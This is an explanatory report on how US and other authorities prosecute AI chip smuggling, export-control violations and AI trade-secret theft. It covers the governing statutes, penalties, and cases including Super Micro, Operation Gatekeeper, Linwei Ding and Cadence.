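# Prosecuting individuals and illicit procurement networks for prohibited AI activity

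## What does the law punish now, and how does a criminal case run?

Governments use criminal law, among other means, to enforce limits on artificial intelligence (AI). It applies to individuals who smuggle AI chips, broker sales that a government has forbidden, or steal a company's AI technology. Some proposals would extend it to people who train AI systems in breach of an international agreement, but no agreement limiting AI training was in force in December 2026. The best-known prosecutions so far are American. They rely on export-control law and on some general criminal laws, such as those against smuggling and money laundering, that Congress wrote without AI in mind.

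An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or know-how may not leave a country, or reach certain users, without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of these rules. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, what it is for, and who the end user is. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the item, who may not be the buyer named on the order. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary civilian uses as well as military or otherwise controlled ones. For example, the AI chips that train a chatbot can also help to design weapons.

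### How the controls cover AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed export controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Under the revised rules, a chip's score is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Exporting a chip that scores 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, does about 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, just above the threshold. Its successor, the H100, scores about three times as much. A second test, based on performance per unit of chip area, covers some less powerful chips.

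The licence requirement depends on where the buyer is based as well as where the goods are going. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the chips and servers that need a licence when they go to a firm whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* adds that this holds even when the firm takes delivery in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale.

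A licence can make the same shipment lawful. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. An exporter who knows the rule and ships an H200 there without a licence commits a crime with a maximum sentence of twenty years. The prosecutor's case therefore depends on the missing licence and has little to do with what the buyer later computes.

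### The crimes that prosecutors charge

The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for that Act (50 U.S.C. 4819) makes it unlawful to violate the export regulations, or to attempt, cause or assist a violation. It also prohibits lying to officials in export paperwork, failing to keep required records, and buying, storing, financing or forwarding an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The law treats a statement to the Commerce Department as continuing in effect, so a seller who certifies an end user and later learns that the end user has changed must report the change in writing.

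That breadth matters because smuggling rarely involves only one person. A procurement network is a group of brokers, front companies, shippers and technicians who obtain controlled goods for a buyer who cannot buy them openly. Most members never carry anything across a border, but under this list the financier and the warehouse owner can be as guilty as the exporter.

An unlawful act is a crime only when the person commits it wilfully, which in US export law means knowing that the conduct is unlawful. This requirement is the offence's mental element, meaning what the accused must have known, intended or risked. The table lists the mental element and maximum prison term for each crime that prosecutors usually charge.

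| Offence | Mental element | Longest prison term per count |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Wilfully | 20 years |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1705) | Wilfully | 20 years |
| Smuggling goods from the United States (18 U.S.C. 554) | Fraudulently or knowingly | 10 years |
| General conspiracy (18 U.S.C. 371) | Agreement to commit a federal crime, plus one act towards it by any member | 5 years |
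| False statements to the government (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knowingly and wilfully | 5 years |
| Money laundering (18 U.S.C. 1956) | For money sent across the border: intent to promote the underlying crime, or knowledge that the money is criminal and the transfer hides it | 20 years |

The emergency economic powers act mainly supports US sanctions, such as those on Iran. It also kept the export regulations in force for many years after an older export statute had lapsed, which is why it appears in so many earlier cases. Its criminal clause, in the U.S. Code (2023), sets the same maximum penalty as the Export Control Reform Act, twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Since 2024, prosecutors have had ten years from the last violation to bring charges under the emergency powers act, as the text in PolicyRisk's *Penalties* shows. The penalty section of the Export Control Reform Act sets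 no time limit of its own, and the general federal limit is five years.

Smuggling is the simpler charge. *Smuggling goods from the United States* (2019), a section of the U.S. Code, covers anyone who knowingly sends goods out of the country contrary to any US law or regulation, and anyone who buys, sells or conceals them beforehand knowing where they are headed. The table includes money laundering because of how these deals are paid for. A foreign buyer who wires money into the United States to fund an illegal export can commit laundering even if the money was honestly earned, because the offence is sending it to promote the crime.

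These terms apply to each count, and prosecutors charge many counts. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists eighteen against one Florida defendant, including nine for money laundering and one for conspiring to commit it. His statutory maximums add up to 330 years. Actual sentences are far shorter than such totals, for reasons explained in the discussion of sentencing below.

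### Fines and blacklists

Most breaches of export rules never reach a criminal court. BIS can impose civil penalties itself, after notice and a chance for an agency hearing. It does not have to prove wilfulness, so even an honest mistake can lead to a fine. The maximum for each violation is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so for a large chip order the limit is twice the order's value. BIS may also revoke a company's licences or forbid it to export controlled items, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

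BIS can also blacklist foreign companies and people, which is not formally a punishment. Suppliers need a licence to send specified items to anyone on its Entity List. BIS can add a name without a conviction, even if the person will never appear in an American court. Under the November 2026 rule, foreigners who take part in evasion risk being added to the list. After a criminal conviction, BIS may separately bar the convicted person from exporting anything from the United States for up to ten years, and may extend the bar to connected people and firms.

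Other countries punish the same conduct less severely, at least under their export statutes, and the differences matter when a network spans several countries. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act sets a maximum of two years in prison for a first offence, with a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods. Singapore's prosecutors can also use the ordinary law of fraud, which carries up to twenty years for a false representation, such as lying to a server supplier about the end user. The European Union has a common list of dual-use items but leaves punishment to its member states. In Germany, an unlicensed export of a listed item ordinarily carries up to five years, and more for people who make a business of it.

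### Where the law stops

Nothing in this body of law makes it a crime to train an AI model, however large. Size is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties. Failure to do so can bring an administrative fine, but the Act provides no prison terms. In the United States, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal power to block models was still only a Senate draft in September. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 had ruled out mandatory licensing before release.

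The November 2026 export rule comes closest to controlling training. BIS wrote it to stop companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips that they rent in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to such companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, but companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain licences, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The duty falls on whoever supplies the chips, so an engineer who trains a model on them commits no offence by doing so. He could be liable for helping to cause an unlicensed export, but a prosecutor would have to link him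 to the supply of the chips and show that he knew the supply was unlawful.

Mills also reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, to obtain export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. If that is right, wilfully sending those models' weights (the numbers that training produces) abroad without a licence would be a crime, although producing the weights would still not be.

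Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the other large gap. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing Chinese firms of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) named the firms as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers in many countries use it, as a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) pointed out in mid-November. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, and breaking those terms is first of all a breach of contract, although the advisory's language ("aggressive, malicious, and targeted") suggests a crime.

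A company may break the law by how it carries out distillation. US officials warned Chinese regulators in July that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The campaigns reportedly ran through hundreds of throwaway and resold accounts under false identities (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). A prosecutor might try to charge that deception as fraud or computer misuse, with the training as the motive.

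Congress had not closed the gap by December 2026. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill that CyberScoop described would create only voluntary standards, and would first have the federal standards agency define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers. A criminal offence would need that definition even more, because no one can wilfully break a rule that doesn't define what it prohibits.

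### From tip to sentence

A case usually starts when someone notices something suspicious. A supplier might doubt a customer's story, a bank might notice odd transfers, or a customs officer might open a box and find something wrong. BIS officers also visit declared end users after delivery to check whether the goods are there.

BIS investigators have wide powers under 50 U.S.C. 4820. They can demand business records, compel testimony by subpoena, seize goods on their way out of the country and make arrests. They can also set up a company and run it commercially as part of an undercover operation. BIS cannot prosecute, so the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. Its lawyers often work with the FBI and Homeland Security as well.

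Prosecutors open a criminal case with either a complaint or an indictment. A complaint is an investigator's sworn statement, which a judge must find sufficient, and it allows a quick arrest. An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in private. Courts often keep either document sealed until the arrest so that the suspect does not flee. After the arrest, a judge decides whether to hold the defendant or release him on bail. If the suspect is abroad, the case may stall, sometimes permanently.

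The prosecution must next disclose the defendant's own statements, the documents it means to use and any material evidence that favours the defence. Disclosure can be the most delicate stage in cases that began with intelligence reports. Most federal defendants then plead guilty, often to fewer or lesser charges. Those who do not can have a jury trial, where the prosecution must prove every element of the offence, including the mental element, beyond reasonable doubt.

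The choice of charge affects how much a guilty plea can reduce a defendant's maximum sentence. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a company owner who had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities faced up to ten years in prison, over exports and attempted exports worth at least $160 million. A chief executive charged under the Export Control Reform Act with a smaller part in the same scheme faced up to twenty years.

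The judge sets the sentence, up to the statutory maximum. Federal judges start from advisory guidelines, which have long recommended 63 to 78 months for a first offender whose export offence evades national security controls, before any reduction for pleading guilty. For other export offences, the starting range is 15 to 21 months. A person convicted under the Act also forfeits the goods, the proceeds and any property used in the crime.

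The law fits some defendants better than others. Export statutes suit the broker, who arranges the deal and knows both ends of it, and the company insider, who signs the false paperwork or tells others to. An engineer who copies his employer's designs is more likely to face the trade-secret statutes, which carry up to ten years in prison for theft and fifteen if he meant to benefit a foreign government. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls one such case, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer. Knowledge and intent are hard to prove against a developer whose software strangers later use for a forbidden purpose, since he may never have met a buyer or touched a shipment. A state employee may be out of reach even if he knew everything, because he acted on his government's orders and that government has no reason to hand him over.

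## Who has been prosecuted over AI chips and AI secrets?

American prosecutors brought at least six chip-smuggling cases against individuals in 2025 and 2026, and Singapore and Taiwan have brought their own. Most of the defendants are brokers, owners of small trading firms, or people who worked for a server maker. The main case against an AI engineer is that of Linwei Ding, who stole trade secrets from Google. Many of the cases are still open, so the routes and values in the table are prosecutors' allegations unless the last column gives a guilty plea or conviction.

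| Defendants | Route | Value or quantity | Main charges | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ting-Wei Sun, Ruei-Tsang Chang (Super Micro case) | US to Southeast Asia to China | About $2.5 billion | Conspiracy to break export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the US | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty and awaits trial; Chang is at large |
| Alan Hao Hsu, Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan (Operation Gatekeeper) | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | At least $160 million | Smuggling; export violations | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty; the judge postponed their trial in June 2026 |
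| Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | Through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 chips exported; two more shipments stopped | Export violations; smuggling; money laundering | Arrests in November 2025 |
| Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang (ALX Solutions) | Through Singapore and Malaysia | At least 20 shipments | Export violations | Arrests in August 2025 |
| Greg Lui | California to China | More than $300 million | Server smuggling | Arrest announced in autumn 2026 |
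| Three men in Singapore | Singapore to Malaysia | About $390 million | Fraud on server suppliers | Charges in February 2025 |
| Nine people in Taiwan | Into China | 74 of 130 servers | Illegal server exports | Indictment in August 2026 |
| Linwei Ding | Google's files to his own accounts | Thousands of pages | Trade-secret theft; economic espionage | Guilty of theft only; a day under one year in prison; appealing |

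### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). That is far more than in any other chip case. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and joined its board in 2023, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor.

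Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. The servers, which held Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, went first to a company in Southeast Asia and then to customers in China, without the licences that US law required. This was a problem for the group because both Super Micro's compliance staff and the Commerce Department wanted to see the servers where the buyer claimed it kept them.

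EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* recounts that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had by then gone to China and that the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies put in their place. A recording from 18 December 2025, the day before a Commerce Department inspection, allegedly captured Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. Staged servers would be much harder for a seller to explain as carelessness than a wrong address.

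Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export-control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The export-control conspiracy alone carries up to twenty years in prison. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York until his sentencing on 8 September 2027, which should fall after Liaw's trial, so the judge can consider any help Sun has given.

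Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left the company's board, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that the court had moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Liaw's lawyer had disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. Five weeks later, EconoTimes gave 3 May 2027 as Liaw's court date, so the trial may have been postponed again. Chang lives in Taiwan, has not appeared in court and remains at large.

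Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. The company dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The second-best documented case is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation by prosecutors in Houston. Alan Hao Hsu owned Hao Global, a Texas company that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. There were more than 7,000 chips, according to court documents obtained by CyberScoop, which works out to roughly $23,000 each. Hsu and his associates falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. More than $50 million was wired from China to help pay for them.

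Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, but the court kept the papers sealed for two months. During that time, agents also arrested Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. In the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong, a Commerce Department agent says the conspiracy began in November 2023, a year before the exports in Hsu's case.

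The Justice Department alleges that Gong's associates obtained the chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for a hidden customer, and that Gong directed workers at several American warehouses who replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company. Yuan allegedly recruited inspectors to check the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal agents detained some of the equipment, he allegedly joined discussions about what story would get it released.

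Both men pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. Hsu agreed to cooperate. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* lists his maximum sentences as ten years for smuggling and five for the export violations, and his sentencing was due on 18 February 2026. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in the whole operation, about a third of the value of the exports in Hsu's plea.

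### The H200 decision

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025. Within hours, President Trump posted that he would let Nvidia ship the H200, one of the two chips in the case, to vetted customers in China. The US government would take 25% of the revenue.

The rule itself changed five weeks after the post, on 13 January 2026, when BIS switched to case-by-case licensing. The new policy also covered AMD's MI325X, and applicants had to meet certain security requirements, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Chips made abroad would first have to enter the United States for laboratory testing and would presumably face a 25% tariff on entry, according to the legal analysis *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). In late February, David Peters, the Commerce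 Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

Sending an H200 to China without a licence was therefore illegal both before and after the decision, which changed only the chance of getting a licence. The new policy did not cover Nvidia's more powerful B200, which was in some of the Super Micro servers.

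Prosecutors in Houston argued that the alleged 2025 shipments had no licence when they took place, whatever President Trump decided later. This seems legally correct, because the offence is complete once the goods leave without permission. Defence lawyers for one of the two men argued that records of Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence, and in early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the government to hand over unpublished presidential material.

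The order's implications beyond this case alarmed the Justice Department. Prosecutors must normally search their own files and those of the investigators who worked with them. Hoyt reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the government's prosecuting arm, which would extend that search to White House papers. The department replied that the papers were privileged. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026), the judge had already indicated that failing to produce them would justify dismissing the case.

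Hoyt changed his mind on 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin. In a single paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, he accepted that prosecutors had met their disclosure duties without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Because of the delay, no jury heard the argument about the H200 that month.

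The records probably could not have helped much on intent. Agents had arrested both men before Trump's announcement, and private White House discussions could not have affected what the men believed in 2025 unless someone told them. The records would have mattered more if they showed that the licensing policy had already changed. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export-control cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors call a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that the policy had not changed.

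The decision does more to weaken prosecutors' argument that the chips matter. The US attorney in Houston had described them as "the building blocks of AI superiority". A jury may find that less convincing now that the government has agreed to allow sales of the same model for a share of the revenue, and a judge may give it less weight at sentencing. Aaron Zelinsky, another former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg that the government was "sending mixed messages" about how much the controls matter. Critics of the sales would say that the original warning was correct. FDD (2026), a Washington research group that favours tight controls, argued that even small shipments of H200s could go straight to the Chinese military.

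### The smaller American cases

In a case in Tampa, Florida, the Justice Department says that Janford Realtor, an estate agency owned and controlled by Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, was a front for buying chips for export and never took part in a property deal. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was in Florida on a student visa. Two shipments took 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

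The theoretical maximum sentence is 330 years for Ho, 230 years for Raymond on twelve counts, and 70 years each for Li and Chen on four counts. Most of the difference comes from money laundering charges, because each wire transfer can be a separate count and the group received more than $3.89 million from China in several payments.

Prosecutors in the Los Angeles area charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang in August 2025 over exports by their company, ALX Solutions. The two had set it up soon after the first chip controls took effect in 2022. It sent at least twenty shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, but it received payment from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China.

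The most recent large case concerns Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested him for allegedly helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers with Nvidia components. Another chip-smuggling prosecution has three defendants, Zheng, Kelly and English.

### Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

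Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so in February 2025 its prosecutors charged two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, and a Chinese national, Li Ming, with fraud instead. The three allegedly lied to server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and K. Shanmugam, the law minister at the time, put the sum involved at about $390 million. In a fraud case the supplier is the victim, and the prosecution doesn't have to show that anything reached China.

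In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people. They allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chip, which is newer than any in the Houston case, entered China. Taiwanese prosecutors have also detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

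### How the schemes resemble each other

The allegations in these cases are similar. A company that looks legitimate buys the hardware and declares an end user in a country that raises no concern. The goods then travel to China, often through Southeast Asia and sometimes under a false description. The main lie is usually about the customer, and the shipping papers can look regular. They did in the Los Angeles case, because exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence at the time. The November 2026 licence requirement for those two countries removes most of that advantage.

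Payments often reveal the scheme because they come from a different country than the declared customer's, which is difficult to explain if that customer is real. Bank records also remain in the United States when the chips and the buyer are beyond prosecutors' reach.

So far, prosecutors have mostly charged people at the American end of the supply chain, where the police can make arrests. They have rarely charged the organisations that train models on the chips, or their employees. In Houston, prosecutors allege that Gong and Yuan conspired with employees of a Chinese AI company and a Hong Kong logistics company, but the Justice Department's announcement named none of those employees as defendants. Court documents later identified the Chinese company that had sought many of the chips.

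### Linwei Ding and the theft of AI secrets

Linwei Ding is closer to the kind of person a law against AI training would apply to. He joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's own AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models. While still at Google he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models.

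A San Francisco jury took three hours to convict him on 29 January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. The jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both offences covered the same stolen material, but economic espionage also requires that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents.

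On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence could not support that element. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government and that his company hoped to build computing capacity for China's needs. But none of his Chinese colleagues appeared to work for the state, and nothing indicated that he meant to give the secrets to officials. The evidence suggested only that he had, in Chhabria's words, "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

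The ruling matters for other AI cases because many Chinese AI developers are private companies that hope to sell to the state. If that hope does not count as intent to benefit a government, prosecutors will need evidence of a closer link, such as messages to officials or payments from them. The theft convictions, which did not require such evidence, stood. Neither charge depended on Ding's plan to train large models.

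The US government could act against Ding's business partners without meeting that standard of proof. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

A second engineer's case was at a much earlier stage that month. Prosecutors accuse a former member of OpenAI's product team of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. A judge kept him in custody after prosecutors argued that he had considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

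### Sentences so far

Ding's prison term is the only one among these cases that press reports describe in detail. On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced him to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. The seven theft counts carried up to ten years each, or seventy in total. Before the acquittals, his theoretical maximum had been 175 years.

He must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, while Business Today gives it as $25,000. Both figures are well below the legal maximum of $250,000 per count.

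This is a poor guide to what a chip smuggler can expect, because sentences for stealing trade secrets depend heavily on the value the court puts on what the thief took, while the guidelines for export offences start from the type of control the defendant evaded. For national security controls, the recommended range begins at more than five years. The EconoTimes round-up of five chip cases mentions guilty pleas, court judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but no prison terms, so some lesser defendants may already have been sentenced. In the largest case, the first sentence will come in September 2027, when Sun returns to court.

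## What does a company pay when it pleads guilty?

Hao Global, the small Texas exporter in Operation Gatekeeper, pleaded guilty alongside its owner. In the largest corporate export cases, by contrast, a company with thousands of employees pays a large sum and usually nobody goes to prison. Those cases concern products other than AI chips, such as chip-design software, chipmaking machines, hard drives and telecoms equipment.

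### How a company becomes guilty

Under a rule that the Supreme Court accepted in 1909, American courts attribute an employee's acts and intentions to the company when he commits a crime within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The company is then guilty too, even if the employee is junior or is breaking company policy. For example, a salesman who ships to a blacklisted customer to meet his quota can make his employer criminally liable even if head office had told him to stop.

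Because one employee's conduct is enough to charge the company, prosecutors have wide discretion over whether to do so. They consider how serious the conduct was, how far up the company it reached, and what the company did once it found out.

The law normally treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate persons, but the parent is liable if the subsidiary acted as its agent. Cadence Design Systems, whose case is described below, admitted that its Chinese subsidiary had acted on its behalf. Anti-Corruption Report's *Cadence’s $140M Settlement Recalibrates Subsidiary Export Control Risks* says some might consider it aggressive to pursue the parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also brought a civil case against a German company with a Shanghai subsidiary, and its *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* alleges 13 violations.

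### Pleas, deferred prosecutions and civil settlements

A guilty plea gives the company a criminal conviction, and a judge imposes the sentence. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file the charge but agree to drop it after a few years if the company admits the facts, pays and reforms. A non-prosecution agreement has similar terms, but prosecutors file no charge. They can also decline the case altogether.

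A civil settlement with BIS involves no conviction and a lower standard of proof than a criminal case. BIS and the Justice Department relied on the same 56 exports by Cadence. BIS needed only to find that the company had "reason to know" who the real buyer was, which includes being aware of a high probability that it was that buyer. To plead guilty, Cadence had to admit that it acted knowingly and wilfully. BIS often adds a suspended denial order, a ban on dealing in US-controlled goods that takes effect only if the company breaks the settlement.

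A company can get more lenient treatment by reporting itself. Cadence settled under a policy of the Justice Department's National Security Division. Under that policy, a company that voluntarily disclosed a violation, cooperated fully and fixed the causes could expect a non-prosecution agreement and no fine. Aggravating factors, such as the involvement of senior managers or unusually sensitive exports, could remove that expectation. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single Corporate Enforcement Policy for nearly all its criminal cases. Prosecutors now decline to charge a company that meets the same conditions without aggravating factors, although it must still give up what it earned from the violation. A company that cooperates without having disclosed first can have its fine cut by at most half.

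Prosecutors look at a company's compliance programme when they decide what to charge, and again when they decide whether the company needs an independent monitor.

In 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute the Universities Space Research Association, a NASA contractor, which is the best result available to a company. One of the association's employees, Jonathan Soong, had secretly sold US Army flight-control software to Beihang University in Beijing, which is on the Entity List. The association disclosed what he had done, and a judge sentenced Soong to 20 months in prison in 2023.

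### Who knew what at Cadence

Cadence, a California company, sells electronic design automation tools, the software and hardware engineers use to lay out and test chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit export control violations. Its tools had reached the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS had put the university on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 for using American parts in supercomputers that the US government believed could simulate nuclear explosions.

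The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) describes how the sales continued. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC) at "54 Beiya Road" in Changsha. No such address existed, but the university's campus included 54 Deya Road.

Sales staff in China knew the most. Three months after the listing, the head of sales there told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 an account executive told a professor at the university that future projects could go ahead under the CSCC name or any other name. Technicians knew too, because they installed the equipment on the campus.

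The evidence about more senior employees is more mixed. In December 2015 a regional vice president of sales sent an invitation to a manager at a university email address. When it bounced, he wrote that his "invitation to CSCC is rejected", which suggests that he treated CSCC and the university as one customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) quotes a June 2017 exchange in which a vice president told a more senior colleague that CSCC was the design arm of the maker of the world's second-fastest supercomputer. The colleague replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up." In April 2020 a credit manager reported finding "literally nothing" about the customer in English. After that, Cadence exported another $15.6 million of goods to the customer. The passages that the order quotes from the 2017 and 2020 exchanges do not name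 the university.

Until 2019 Cadence had a single export control officer, who had emailed staff on the day of the listing to warn them that sales to the university would need licences. A compliance review in 2020 connected CSCC with the university, and Cadence closed the account that September. Cadence then agreed to let CSCC hand its contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared personnel with CSCC. One employee described the two as "the same customer", and Cadence kept transferring software and chip designs until February 2021.

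According to the plea agreement, there were at least 56 unlawful exports, worth $45,305,317. The Department of Justice's press release, *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, puts the number at 59. About $9.9 million of the $45,305,317 was for equipment that Cadence had lent, not sold, to the customer.

### What Cadence paid

Cadence's criminal and civil penalties add up to $213 million, but the company paid less than that because each agency gave it credit for part of its payment to the other.

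| Part of the penalty | Amount set | Amount paid after credits |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $72.5 million | $47.7 million |
| Criminal forfeiture | $45.3 million | $45.3 million |
| BIS civil penalty | $95.3 million | $47.7 million |
| Total | $213.1 million | $140.6 million |

The maximum criminal fine was $90.6 million, twice the gain from the offence. Prosecutors took off 20% because Cadence cooperated and improved its compliance programme. Cadence got no credit for disclosure because it had not reported itself to the department in time. It did not get full credit for cooperation because it had not taken the initiative to obtain some employees' messages or arrange interviews with some staff in China.

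After the credits, Cadence paid each of the two agencies a fine of exactly $47,656,000. Together these equal the BIS penalty, so Cadence in effect paid the larger of the two original fines once, plus the forfeiture. Even without the 20% discount, the criminal fine would have been smaller than the BIS penalty, so the same method would have produced the same total. The discount therefore saved Cadence money only if the agencies considered it when they set BIS's figure, which they may have done, since they coordinated the two cases.

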